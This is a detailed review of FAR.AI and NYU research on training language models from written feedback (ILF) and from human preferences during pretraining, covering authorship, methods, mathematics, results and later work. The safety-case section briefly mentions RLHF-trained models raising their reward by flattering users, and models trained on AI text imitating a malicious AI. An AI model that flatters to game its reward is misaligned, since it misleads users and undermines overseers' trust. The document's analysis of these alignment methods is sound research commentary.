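# FAR.AI's early work with Ethan Perez and New York University on language feedback and pretraining with human preferences

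## What did FAR contribute to the NYU projects?

The Fund for Alignment Research (FAR), now called FAR.AI, is an AI safety non-profit in Berkeley, California. Between 2021 and 2024, several researchers with ties to FAR worked with Ethan Perez and others at New York University (NYU) to develop two methods for getting language models to write what people want. Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) trains a model on outputs revised according to written criticism. Pretraining with human feedback (PHF) uses human preferences in the earliest stage of training, where developers normally leave them out.

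### Training on human judgments

A language model assigns probabilities to the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers run a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, through the model and adjust its parameters to make the words that come next more probable. The resulting model imitates whatever was in the text, including insults and faulty code. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. In 2022, nearly all work on fitting models to human preferences happened after pretraining, much of it by fine-tuning.

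The best-known method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one, which is called comparison feedback. Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that gives any output a score r. In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so fitting the reward model to thousands of comparisons pushes the scores of preferred outputs above those of rejected ones. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its outputs score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. Developers can also skip the reinforcement learning, sample N outputs and keep the highest-scoring one, which is called best-of-N.

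A person's choice between two outputs carries at most one bit of information and leaves out the reason for the choice. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed using written comments instead. A later post by the method's developers, *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, gives the example of an agent that runs to the right, reaches a goal and wins a person's approval. The approval alone does not show whether the person liked the goal or the running to the right, but a written comment can. A comment can also identify an error and come close to giving the fix. In an example from *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023), the comment on a faulty program points out that the code adds up the three smallest numbers in a list instead of the three smallest positive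 numbers.

Language feedback gives more information per judgment, but not necessarily more per dollar. The ILF developers conceded in their post that comparisons are much easier to collect than good written feedback. Once trained on human judgments, a reward model can also score new outputs without more human work, whereas each new round of ILF needs somebody to write new comments. So the case for language feedback in 2022 rested on an empirical bet that a small number of comments would help enough to justify the effort of writing them.

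PHF started from a different concern, that models learn from unwanted text in pretraining and developers try to undo this only afterwards. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) cited evidence that large models are slow to forget what they learned in pretraining, which would make the effects of that text hard to undo.

### "A technical team as a service"

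In October 2021, before FAR's public launch, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, recommended a grant of $425,800 to FAR for salaries and equipment. Perez, then a doctoral student at NYU, led the work and planned to hire and supervise four engineers for projects on misalignment in language models, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intend. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $463,693 over 18 months for Perez to lead research on the same subject. In mid-2022, FAR advertised for research engineers at $50 to $100 an hour. At the bottom of that range, a full-time year costs about $100,000, so the October 2021 grant would have paid four engineers for roughly one year.

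FAR launched publicly in July 2022 under four leaders. Perez had just finished at NYU, and the other three were doctoral candidates: Adam Gleave and Scott Emmons at the University of California, Berkeley, and Claudia Shi at Columbia University. They had noticed that many academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but had no institution to hire them through, while many capable people wanted to work on AI safety but had no way to enter the field. They intended FAR to connect these two groups.

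FAR's leaders called the offer "a technical team as a service" and contrasted it with the work of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which already supported many of the same researchers. BERI provided operational support, mostly by hiring the people its partners asked for, and worked mainly with whole laboratories. FAR meant to recruit, train and manage its own technical staff, who would help individual researchers. It was also more selective than BERI, and would choose the projects it considered most promising if demand exceeded its staff's capacity. FAR covered the cost from its general funding but planned to charge heavy users at cost later.

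At launch the service was small. In a job advertisement from that summer, *Operations Manager*, FAR counted six full-time-equivalent staff, many of them junior, and four core partners. It said its current focus was the research of Gleave, Emmons, Perez and Shi, who also ran FAR. Trial collaborations with Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley and David Krueger's at Cambridge had only begun. FAR was not yet an independent legal entity and operated under a fiscal sponsor, the charity Players Philanthropy Fund. It engaged people as contractors because this arrangement did not let it employ them directly. This matters for working out who contributed what, because a FAR contractor could also be a visiting researcher at NYU and list either affiliation, or both, on a paper.

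### Who worked on which paper

Four papers cover the two lines of work. Three are named above. The fourth, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), repeated the 2022 summarization study with far more data. The authors' stated affiliations are as follows.

| Paper | Authors who list FAR | Authors who do not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scheurer and colleagues, April 2022 | none | Scheurer, Campos, Chan, Chen, Cho, Perez |
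| Korbak and colleagues, February 2023 | Korbak, Perez | Shi, Chen, Bhalerao, Buckley, Phang, Bowman |
| Scheurer and colleagues, March 2023 | Scheurer, Korbak, Chan, Perez | Campos, Chen, Cho |
| Chen and colleagues, March 2023 | Scheurer, Korbak, Chan, Perez | Chen, Campos, Bowman, Cho |

(The Shi in the table is Kejian Shi of NYU, not FAR's Claudia Shi.)

Everyone in the FAR column also lists NYU. Jérémy Scheurer had a master's degree in computer science from ETH Zurich, and FAR writes on its profile page, *Jérémy Scheurer*, that he "used to work at FAR.AI with Ethan Perez". On the profile *Tomek Korbak*, FAR writes something similar about Tomasz Korbak, then a doctoral student at the University of Sussex, but names both Perez and Samuel Bowman as people he worked with. FAR's page *Jun Shern Chan* lists papers but gives no role, so the evidence for Chan's tie to FAR is the affiliation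 lines of the 2023 papers. Having a page is weak evidence on its own, since FAR also has one for *Angelica Chen*, who never lists FAR as an affiliation.

NYU gave the group its senior academics and the lead author of one of the four papers. Chen, who led the code paper, was a doctoral student at NYU's Center for Data Science. Her adviser, Kyunghyun Cho, had also advised Perez. Jon Ander Campos held a Spanish doctoral grant and a second affiliation at the University of the Basque Country. Bowman was at NYU, and on the pretraining paper he also lists Anthropic, the AI company Perez had joined by then.

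The April 2022 paper lists NYU as the only affiliation for Scheurer, Chan and Perez, and FAR appears in neither the affiliations nor the acknowledgements. Yet when FAR launched three months later, it presented the method as something its own research had already led to, and it still lists the paper among its publications. The funding probably explains the discrepancy. Scheurer and Chan thank Open Philanthropy for money that "enabled this research", and Open Philanthropy had made its grant to FAR, for engineers under Perez, six months before the paper came out. FAR had not yet launched publicly in April 2022, so leaving it off the title page would have been natural.

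It is unclear whether Scheurer and Chan were among the four engineers. *Few-shot Adaptation Works with UnpredicTable Data* (Chan, Pieler and colleagues, 2022), another of Perez's projects on FAR's site, has exactly four authors besides Perez: Chan, Michael Pieler, Jonathan Jao and Scheurer. But Open Philanthropy's grant pages name only Perez, and the thanks in the 2022 paper would fit a personal grant just as well as a salary paid through FAR.

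The affiliations listed on these papers are a poor guide to employment. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), a journal article that merged the summarization and code studies, still gives FAR as an affiliation for Korbak, Chan and Perez. Scheurer had moved to another organisation, and a footnote places the work "while at NYU". Scheurer's work on the same method thus appears under NYU in 2022, under NYU and FAR in 2023, and under NYU again in 2024.

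None of the four papers states in its main text or acknowledgements which author did what. The journal article adds only that Chen and Scheurer contributed equally. Outside readers cannot tell from this who designed ILF, wrote the code or ran the experiments. Scheurer and colleagues did mention in 2023 that the 2022 study used feedback written by its own authors.

The acknowledgements are more specific about computing and funding. NYU's high-performance computing centre supported the code and pretraining papers, and all four papers acknowledge OpenAI for access to its models and for credits to use them. The credits were essential to the summarization work because it fine-tuned GPT-3, which outsiders could use only through OpenAI's paid interface. Collecting the data and running the human evaluations for the 2023 summarization paper cost $40,000, close to a tenth of the October 2021 grant.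 The paper does not state who paid.

FAR contributed people to the projects. Its contribution to ILF looks substantial, since Scheurer led both summarization papers and shared the lead on the journal article, and Chan and Korbak worked alongside him. Its contribution to PHF is smaller. Only two of the eight authors list FAR, NYU provided the computing, and Korbak credits a Leverhulme doctoral scholarship and Open Philanthropy for support. The pretraining paper's acknowledgements list Gleave, Emmons and Claudia Shi among some thirty people thanked for conversations and feedback. Perez was at once a leader of FAR, the recipient of its service and an NYU researcher, so dividing his supervision between the two institutions would be artificial.

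### Where FAR and the researchers went

FAR soon moved from lending technical staff to doing most of its research in-house, according to its end-of-year review, *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023). It then had 12 full-time staff and had produced 13 papers. FAR still gave training from language feedback as an example of its work. It wanted more capacity to cultivate other people's research agendas, but its researchers and engineers had limited time. It had begun offering other kinds of support, including a shared office in Berkeley and workshops for machine-learning researchers. Early on, FAR had considered bringing its research leads in-house. Perez joined Anthropic instead, and FAR's profile *Ethan Perez* now describes him as a former collaborator. By July 2026, FAR's staff page, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, listed about twenty technical staff and none of the language-feedback researchers.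 Of the four people who launched FAR, Gleave was its chief executive and Claudia Shi was an outside collaborator.

The researchers stayed in AI safety. Scheurer went to Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo's job advertisement *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)*, still online in August 2026, lists him on its evaluations team. Korbak worked on honesty training at Anthropic and then at the UK government's AI Security Institute before joining OpenAI, where he works on monitoring AI agents for misalignment. He gives this history in *Tomek Korbak*, a profile for the research mentoring programme MATS, and describes his time with Perez as a visit to NYU, without mentioning FAR. Chan did contract work for OpenAI's Preparedness team and was on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team by mid-2025. His personal website, *Chan Jun Shern*, does not mention FAR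 either.

FAR wanted to be a stepping stone into the field, and three out of three is a good record, though we can't know where they would have gone without FAR. Their co-authors without a FAR affiliation also went to AI companies: Bowman to Anthropic and Campos, judging by the e-mail address on the journal article, to Cohere. Korbak was already writing a doctoral thesis on RLHF and hardly needed help entering the field. Scheurer, who had just finished a master's degree, and Chan, who had previously calibrated sensors for self-driving cars, are much closer to the people FAR wanted to help.

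## How does a model learn from written feedback, and did it write better summaries?

Fine-tuning needs examples of good outputs, which comments on bad outputs don't provide. ILF has a language model revise its output in line with the comment, then trains the model on the revision. Scheurer and colleagues tried this on summaries of Reddit posts, first with 100 comments they wrote themselves and then with up to 5,000 from paid annotators.

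### From a comment to a training example

In the first worked example in the appendix of the 2022 paper by Scheurer and colleagues, a woman posted on Reddit that she suspected her boyfriend of lying about a visit to an old flame. A version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions summarized the post as a question about whether she should ask her committed boyfriend if he lied.

One of the researchers then wrote a comment of about 100 words. The researcher asked to remove the word "committed" because the post did not emphasize it, and to add that the supposed visit happened early in the relationship, that the boyfriend had denied it when they were both drunk, and that he had lied before. The comment also described her dilemma. Asking might bring her peace, but she had already brought the matter up once.

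The researchers gave the same model the post, its first summary and the comment, and asked it to write an improved summary. It produced 20 refinements. They picked the one closest in meaning to the comment, using an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. The chosen refinement left out "committed" and mentioned the early visit, the denial and the earlier lies. For comparison, they had the model improve its summary without the comment. That version still contained "committed" and added little except that she was torn.

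Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 posts, each paired with its winning refinement. The training examples left out the first summaries and the comments, so the fine-tuned model can summarize new posts without human comments.

In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues kept these steps but changed the selection. They asked the instruction-tuned model whether a refinement incorporated the comment, and used the probabilities of its two possible answers as a score:

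R = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

They averaged the score over five wordings of the question and chose among five refinements per post. They also presented ILF as a loop in which the fine-tuned model writes the next batch of first outputs and people comment on them.

In principle, ILF fine-tunes the same model that wrote the first outputs. OpenAI did not let outsiders fine-tune the instruction-tuned model, so both studies fine-tuned the original GPT-3 on that model's text instead. GPT-3 could improve just by imitating the better-trained model, even without feedback. The researchers therefore also fine-tuned GPT-3 on the unrevised first summaries. ILF has to outperform this baseline to show that the revisions helped.

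### The mathematics

Let R(x|c) be the quality of a summary x of a post c. The developers of ILF want the model to match a target distribution p\* in which better summaries are more probable:

p\*(x|c) ∝ exp(β R(x|c))

A larger β puts more of the probability on the best summaries. To bring the model π close to p\*, the researchers minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Here it is the sum over all x of p\*(x|c) log [p\*(x|c) / π(x|c)]. Only π depends on the model's parameters, so minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing the sum of p\*(x|c) log π(x|c), which is ordinary supervised learning on summaries drawn from p\*.

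Nobody can draw summaries from p\*, so the developers use importance sampling. They draw from a more convenient distribution q and weight each sample by p\*(x|c)/q(x|c) to correct for the difference. In ILF, sampling from q means writing a first summary, getting a comment on it and writing a refinement. The comments should bring q closer to p\*, because they push the refinements towards what people want.

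The weights are still impossible to calculate, because finding q(x|c) would mean summing over every first summary and every comment that could have led to x. The developers assume that q is about the same for all refinements of a post, and they replace the unknown quality R(x|c) with the model's answer about whether the refinement incorporated the comment. Then they let β go to infinity, which gives all the weight to the refinement with the highest score. Training then maximizes log π(x_best|c), the log-probability of that refinement.

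A reviewer for the journal that published the merged 2024 article complained that the mathematics "is not very related to the method", because nobody can divide by q. The developers answered in their draft replies, *"Learning from natural language feedback" review responses*, that they had accidentally deleted the passage with the assumption about q. The infinite β makes that assumption unnecessary, because the highest-scoring refinement in a fixed set is chosen whatever the values of q. But an infinite β also reduces p\* to the single best summary of each post, which weakens the developers' argument that ILF, unlike reinforcement learning, is meant to produce a diverse range of good outputs. The substitution for R seems the hardest step to defend, because a summary can incorporate a comment and still be bad.

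The developers also describe ILF as Bayesian inference, like RLHF. Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution and updates it on evidence to get a posterior. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley applied this to RLHF with its usual penalty for drifting from the original model π₀. RLHF then maximizes the average reward r minus β times the KL divergence from π₀, and the best possible solution is

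π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. (Here β divides the reward, so a small β makes the reward count for more.) The original model is the prior, the reward is the evidence and π\* is the posterior. The result was not entirely new: *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and traces it to earlier work on treating control problems as inference.

For ILF, the evidence is that an output is of high quality, and the developers set the probability of this proportional to exp(R/β). Collecting comments and refinements approximates the updated distribution, and fine-tuning moves the model towards it. ILF and reinforcement learning can thus both be seen as reweighting the model's original output distribution by quality. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model according to the rewards for its own samples, while ILF trains it to imitate selected revisions.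 The shared framework doesn't show that the two methods produce equally good models.

### The 2022 result

ILF can work only if models can follow a comment. To test this, the researchers generated sentences with up to ten offensive words and told models to remove one, two or three particular words and change nothing else. In the 2023 version of the test, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, returned exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 8.2% of the time, and the two smaller ones less than 2%. The instruction-tuned version of the largest model did no better, at 35.8%.

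The researchers concluded that only the largest models could use feedback, and they used only those models for the summaries. An exact match is a strict criterion, but a score of 38.5% is still weak support for their claim that large models "accurately incorporate feedback".

In the 2022 study, the researchers compared the fine-tuned ILF model's summaries of 100 new posts with the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts. The ILF model had a win rate of 51.0 ± 5.0% (± standard error), compared with 44.0 ± 5.0% for GPT-3 fine-tuned on the first summaries and 35.0 ± 4.8% for the instruction-tuned model. On this basis, the researchers reported "roughly human-level summarization ability" from 100 comments.

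The sample of 100 posts was small for such a strong conclusion, and one of the researchers did all the judging for this comparison. Against the model fine-tuned on first summaries, ILF won 57.0 ± 5.0% of the time, less than one and a half standard errors from a tie. The human standard was also low, as the next study showed. The researchers did describe these findings as initial and planned a larger evaluation.

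### The 2023 study

For the larger study, the researchers selected 31 annotators through the data-labelling company Surge AI. The training set had 5,000 posts and the test set had 698. For each training post, an annotator picked the better of two summaries, commented on the most important shortcoming of a third summary, and wrote an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). Of the comments, 77% concerned missing information and 16% concerned accuracy.

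Evaluators preferred the annotators' summaries to the Reddit users' 72.0 ± 3.2% of the time, so a given win rate against the annotators' summaries is a stronger result than the same win rate in the 2022 study.

Before any fine-tuning, the researchers used 500 other posts to check what made the refinements better. Evaluators preferred refinements to the first summaries 59.4% of the time even when the model had seen no comment. The figure rose to 63.9% with the comment, and to 69.1% with both the comment and the selection step, which also relies on the comment. Each figure had a standard error of about two points. About half of the improvement over an even 50% split came from telling the model to do better, without any comment.

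The comments affected the content of the refinements. The selected refinements fixed the main problem named in the comment 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for refinements made without the comment. But neither study fine-tuned a model on refinements made without comments, so we can't tell how much the comments contributed to the final model's performance.

In the selection step, refinements chosen by asking the model beat randomly chosen ones 56.0 ± 3.0% of the time. Choosing the longest refinement did better, winning 65.0 ± 2.7% of the time, and the embedding method from 2022 did no better than chance. The developers told a reviewer that people often prefer longer text even when the content is the same, and that they did not want to rely on this. That's a fair reason not to select by length, but the same bias could have affected the evaluators throughout. The first summaries averaged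 29 tokens, the annotators' own summaries averaged 41, and most comments asked for more information. Some of the gain from ILF may therefore come from length, although the 48-token limit on summaries restricts how much.

Scheurer and colleagues evaluated the final models twice, comparing a different set of methods each time. The table gives win rates against the annotators' summaries, in percent, for methods using all 5,000 training posts.

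| Method | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, unmodified | 22.5 ± 1.6 | not included |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on first summaries | 27.3 ± 1.7 | not included |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9 ± 1.7 | 35.4 ± 1.8 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on refinements (ILF) | 31.3 ± 1.7 | 36.0 ± 1.8 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, best-of-64 | better than all of the above | 45.1 ± 1.9 |
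| ILF, best-of-64 | not included | 50.8 ± 1.9 |

The researchers emphasized that ILF beat fine-tuning on human summaries. Its lead was 2.4 points in the first evaluation, about the size of the standard error if we treat the two win rates as independent, and 0.6 points in the second. Both evaluations used the same summaries from these two models, yet the win rate rose by 4.7 points for ILF and 6.5 points for fine-tuning on human summaries. The researchers attributed these increases to the different comparison methods and to noise in human judgments. ILF led at every training set size, so it may have a small real advantage, but it is safer to conclude that the two methods are about equally good.

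Even a tie would be interesting, because the human summaries were clearly better than the refinements. The researchers suggest that refinements are easier for GPT-3 to imitate because they are closer to what it would already write, and GPT-3 did assign them a higher probability than the human summaries. But the researchers were surprised that fine-tuning on refinements moved the model further from the original GPT-3 than fine-tuning on human summaries did.

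To reach the human-level result of 50.8%, the researchers trained a reward model on the 5,000 comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the ILF model for each post. With the same reward model but no ILF, the instruction-tuned GPT-3 reached 45.1%. The researchers infer from the difference of 5.7 points that comments and comparisons teach a model different things. This difference is the study's best evidence for ILF, at about two standard errors. But they did not try best-of-64 on GPT-3 fine-tuned on human or first summaries, so the extra points could have come from fine-tuning in general.

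### What happened to the 100-comment result

With 100 comments, ILF had a win rate of 19.6 ± 1.5%, the same as fine-tuning on 100 first summaries and below the unmodified instruction-tuned model's 22.5%. ILF had done better than both in 2022.

Scheurer and colleagues list several differences that could explain this. In 2022 they had judged the summaries themselves, on 100 posts instead of 698, and had used different prompts and training settings. The human summaries were also weaker then, which would explain why all the win rates were higher in 2022, but not why the order of the methods changed.

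They favour the explanation that the comments were different. The 2022 instructions required each comment to say how to improve the summary, and the researchers often wrote out what the ideal version should contain. The comment about the boyfriend is several times longer than the summary it criticizes and includes nearly everything the refinement needed. The annotators' comments, by contrast, averaged 20 tokens and covered a single shortcoming. If this explanation is right, the 2022 result depended on experts putting most of a good summary into each comment, which is close to writing the summary for the model.

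The loop did not clearly help either. After two and three rounds with 100 comments per round, the models won 49.4 ± 1.9% and 50.9 ± 1.9% of comparisons against GPT-3 fine-tuned on 200 and 300 refinements, respectively, from the first round alone. When the researchers instead pooled the refinements from all rounds and fine-tuned GPT-3 from scratch, the three-round model won 55.6% of the time but the two-round model won only 48.9%. They suspect that a model forgets what it learned earlier when it is fine-tuned several times in a row, but they could not explain why pooling two rounds failed to help.

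### What a comment costs

Annotators took 182.5 seconds on average to write a comment and 61.5 seconds to compare two summaries. At those speeds, 5,000 comments take about 250 hours and 5,000 comparisons about 85. The study gives no sign that comments were a better use of annotators' time, though a comment may well carry more than three times as much information as a comparison. The comparisons alone brought the instruction-tuned model to 45.1%, and the comments alone brought GPT-3 to 36.0%. These results aren't directly comparable, because the two methods started from different models and best-of-64 generates 64 summaries for every one it delivers.

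Comments had only a slight advantage over ideal summaries written by people. Training on either gave about the same result, but an ideal summary took 195.5 seconds to write, 13 seconds more than a comment.

In their draft replies to the reviewers, the developers conceded that they lacked the resources to measure how many comparisons one comment is worth, but they guessed that comments would be cheaper overall. Later research, such as *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), has reported needing fewer samples, but the number of samples doesn't show how long each one takes to produce.

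### FAR's description

In its November 2023 research summary, *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (2023), FAR made two misleading statements about the work of Scheurer and others. It credited them with "a method to learn a reward function from language feedback" and said one could use it to fine-tune a model to summarize "with only 100 samples of human feedback".

ILF uses comments to produce better training examples and does not learn a reward function. To select among the examples, it scores them by asking an existing model a question, without training that model on the comments. The researchers trained reward models only on comparisons.

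Eight months before FAR published its summary, the larger study had found that fine-tuning a model on 100 comments worked no better than fine-tuning it on unrevised summaries. The figure of 100 also excludes the human work behind the instruction-tuned model that wrote the refinements. OpenAI had trained that model on human demonstrations and on outputs that people had rated highly. In the 2024 journal article, Chen and colleagues wrote that roughly human-level summaries needed 5,000 examples, each of which included a comparison as well as a comment.

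## Did the method work for code, and what became of it?

In the summarization studies, a language model judged whether a refinement was good. For code, researchers can instead use unit tests, which run a program on inputs with known answers. In the code study, Chen and colleagues set the quality R to 1 for a program that passes all its tests and to 0 for any other. This removes the weakest step in the mathematics of ILF. A faulty program can still pass its unit tests, especially in this study, where each problem had only three.

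### The experiment

The researchers measured success with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs sampled for a problem passes all the tests. They sampled n = 30 programs per problem, counted the c programs that passed, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, so the fraction is the chance of choosing only failures. If 3 of the 30 programs pass, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 72%.

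The researchers used CodeGen-Mono, a freely available code model with 6.1 billion parameters, and Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a benchmark of 974 short exercises for beginners. The model failed all 30 attempts on about a third of the problems. For each of these problems, an annotator picked a failed program that looked easy to fix, explained what was wrong with it, and repaired it with as few edits as possible. The researchers kept 195 of the annotated programs.

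The researchers then divided the benchmark into new parts. They trained a separate refinement model on human repairs for the 44 annotated problems in the first part, because CodeGen-Mono was bad at following comments. With one worked example in its prompt, CodeGen-Mono reached a pass@1 of 2.0% and a pass@10 of 13.8% on repairs. The refinement model, a fine-tuned copy of CodeGen-Mono, reached a pass@1 of 19% and a pass@10 of 47% on the 128 annotated problems in the second part. It produced at least one working repair for 78 of them (61%). The researchers took one working repair for each of those problems and fine-tuned a fresh copy of CodeGen-Mono to write the repaired program from the problem description alone.

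The last part was a test set of 100 problems, including some that the original model could already solve. The table gives the results in percent.

| What CodeGen-Mono was fine-tuned on | pass@1 | pass@10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing further | 26 | 59 |
| The benchmark's own solutions | 22 | 63 |
| Human repairs | 33 | 68 |
| Refinements based on human comments (ILF) | 36 | 68 |
| GPT-3.5 comments and refinements, one example in the prompt | 19 | 55 |
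| GPT-3.5 comments and refinements, two examples in the prompt | 25 | 59 |

ILF raised pass@1 by 10 points over the original model. The researchers also reported a 64% relative improvement over fine-tuning on the benchmark's solutions, but this overstates the benefit because fine-tuning on those solutions had lowered the model's pass@1. They suspect that the solutions were too unlike what CodeGen-Mono would write itself. The model gave more of them a very low probability.

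ILF beat human repairs by 3 points at pass@1 and matched them at pass@10. With 100 test problems, the standard error of a 36% pass rate could be nearly 5 points. Using the same problems for both methods makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but I would still treat the result as a tie. A tie is useful if comments cost less than repairs, as the researchers assumed. They did not time the two separately. A comment and a repair together took 27 minutes on average and cost $23.

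ILF required 172 human comments, 44 to train the refinement model and 128 to produce the final training data, plus 44 human repairs. The researchers emphasized a lower figure of 122 comments, which includes only the 78 from the second part that led to working refinements.

The small dataset also makes it hard to tell what the model learned. Formatting was the most common subject in a sample of the human comments, at 36%, so some of the improvement may come from learning the expected format rather than better programming. The researchers called the study a proof of concept. It tested one model on one set of beginners' exercises, which isn't enough to show whether the gains would carry over to harder code.

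### Did the comments matter?

To check whether CodeGen-Mono used the comments, Chen and colleagues shuffled them so that each failed program came with a comment about a different program. Pass@10 on repairs fell from 13.8% to 4.0%. This is good evidence that the content of the comments mattered, although the irrelevant comments could also have confused the model and made it do worse than it would have with no comments.

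The comparison between human and model-written comments is harder to interpret because, in the GPT-3.5 versions, the model wrote both the comments and the refinements, so the low scores could be due to either. The researchers read 50 comments from each source and found that the human comments addressed 1.8 bugs on average, compared with 1.1 for the model's. GPT-3.5 often praised faulty code, and 8% of its comments were unrelated to the problem. Yet its refinements were often correct even when its comments were not, which suggests that a stronger model may not need much feedback to fix a beginner's program.

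The more bugs a comment addressed, the less often the refinement model's code passed the tests. The researchers suggested splitting up comments that covered several bugs and having the model deal with one bug at a time.

### The journal article

In the 2024 article in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Chen and colleagues generalized the mathematics to cover both summaries and code, and gave a fuller list of limits. They had tested only short outputs, had needed a different measure of quality for each task, and did not yet know how to run many rounds without the model forgetting earlier feedback.

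The abstract no longer gives the gain in code as "38% relative". It now reports an improvement from 22% to 36%, which is easier to understand, but the 22% is the score of a model made worse by training on the benchmark's solutions. The original model's 26% appears only later. The abstract also still describes ILF as more sample-efficient than training on demonstrations alone. The developers were more careful in their 2023 forum post, *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, where they wrote that "we do not demonstrate higher sample efficiency in our papers".

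Two reviewers asked the developers to try GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as the refinement model, according to the to-do list in *"Learning from natural language feedback" review responses*. The developers did so and concluded that prompting an existing model is often enough. One reviewer wanted a longer discussion of limitations, and another wanted a statement on broader impacts, including the biases that crowd workers or self-generated feedback might introduce. The developers marked all these requests as done.

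One unmarked experiment, to be done "only if time permits," was to check whether the refinement model still works without the comments. It was probably the most important item on the list, because without it we know that comments helped the original CodeGen-Mono repair code, but not how much they helped a model trained specifically for repairs.

### The safety case

The main safety argument for ILF in *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback* was that it supervises the process by which a model learns or works, while RLHF supervises only the outcome. A model trained with RLHF may raise its reward in any way that works, for instance by flattering the user. In ILF, people's comments shape the text the model learns to imitate, so people have more control over how the model changes. The developers also thought comments could guide a model's exploration during a long task, such as research, by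 correcting it at each step.

Their experiments did not test this argument. Annotators commented on finished summaries and programs. In the code study, refinements entered the training set because they passed the tests, which is supervision by outcome. The argument might hold for comments on a model's intermediate steps, but testing that would require a different experiment.

A second argument for ILF was that it uses supervised fine-tuning, which some alignment researchers consider safer than reinforcement learning. The developers presented this as an open debate and acknowledged a risk in their own approach. ILF trains a model to predict text written by AI systems, and such a model might at some point predict what a malicious AI would write. The developers also conceded that ILF does not solve scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models on work that people can't reliably evaluate.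 ILF depends on useful human comments, which people can't write if they can't see what is wrong with an output.

One commenter on the post pointed out that optimizing hard for reward in RLHF produces nonsense, and asked whether the same happens when developers select the refinement that "best incorporates the feedback". This seems a fair worry about summarization, where a model makes the selection. Choosing from only five refinements applied mild optimization pressure, but the pressure would grow with more refinements or more rounds. The commenter also expected that the best models could already write the feedback themselves, and objected that a paper on accurate code generation advances a dangerous capability along with a safety method. The post doesn't directly answer this last objection. The developers did accept another correction, that they had confused goal misspecification, where the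 training signal rewards the wrong thing, with goal misgeneralization, where a model learns the wrong goal from a correct signal.

### Constitutional AI

The developers wrote in the same post that Constitutional AI uses a single iteration of ILF as its first step. Anthropic published Constitutional AI in December 2022 as a way to make an assistant harmless with far fewer human judgments. In the first stage, a model answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer using a written principle, and revises it. Anthropic repeated the criticism and revision several times, then fine-tuned a model on the revisions. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers before reinforcement learning.

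The first stage follows the same steps as ILF: output, written criticism, revision, fine-tuning. But the criticism comes from a model and follows a general principle, while the original ILF relies on a person's comment about a particular output. The first stage also has no step that picks the best of several refinements. Anthropic's researchers found that, for larger models, revisions written without criticism were about as harmless as those written with it. If that holds more generally, the criticism is the least essential part of the procedure when the model is good and the instruction is clear.

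The Constitutional AI paper, whose many authors include Perez and Bowman, cites the 2022 summarization paper and two other works on self-criticism and language feedback as very similar to its supervised stage. This shows that Anthropic's researchers knew the earlier work, but not that they took the idea from it. The method's developers didn't introduce the name "ILF" until 2023, after the Constitutional AI paper came out.

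### Later methods

By 2025, researchers were training models on written feedback in several ways that do without ILF's refinements. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train a model to produce its original response when given the comment that the response received. Afterwards they put a favourable comment in the prompt, and the model writes the kind of response that would earn it. In the ideal case, the probability of a response o to a request x, given a favourable comment c⁺, is

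π(o|x, c⁺) ∝ π₀(o|x) p(c⁺|x, o)

where π₀ is the original model and the last factor is the probability that the response earns the comment. This keeps the Bayesian reasoning behind ILF and changes the training data. Bad responses are now useful too, since the model learns what kind of comment they attract. Luo and colleagues cite the 2024 journal article and dispute an assumption they find in it and similar work, that feedback is informative and reliably leads to better revisions. Real users are often vague or emotional.

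On five mathematics benchmarks, their method raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, from 27.0% to 38.7%. A standard reinforcement learning method reached 38.4%. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 32.8% with imitation user comments and 35.3% with professional-style reviews, so rough feedback was worse but still usable. GPT-5-nano wrote all the comments with access to the correct answers, so the study did not test the method on the messy human feedback that motivated it. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* had earlier used a similar approach, conditioning a model's outputs on written feedback.

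In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) study when learning from comments can, in theory, work better than learning from rewards. Their learner tries a series of actions and sees comments but never the reward. They measure difficulty roughly as the length of the longest series of attempts in which each one can still surprise the learner after the earlier comments. Suppose a solution has L steps with S options for each. The difficulty grows as S to the power of L if the learner hears only whether the whole solution is right, as S times L if a comment identifies the first wrong step, and as L if the comment also corrects that step. With ten options and five steps, these come to 100,000, 50 and 5.

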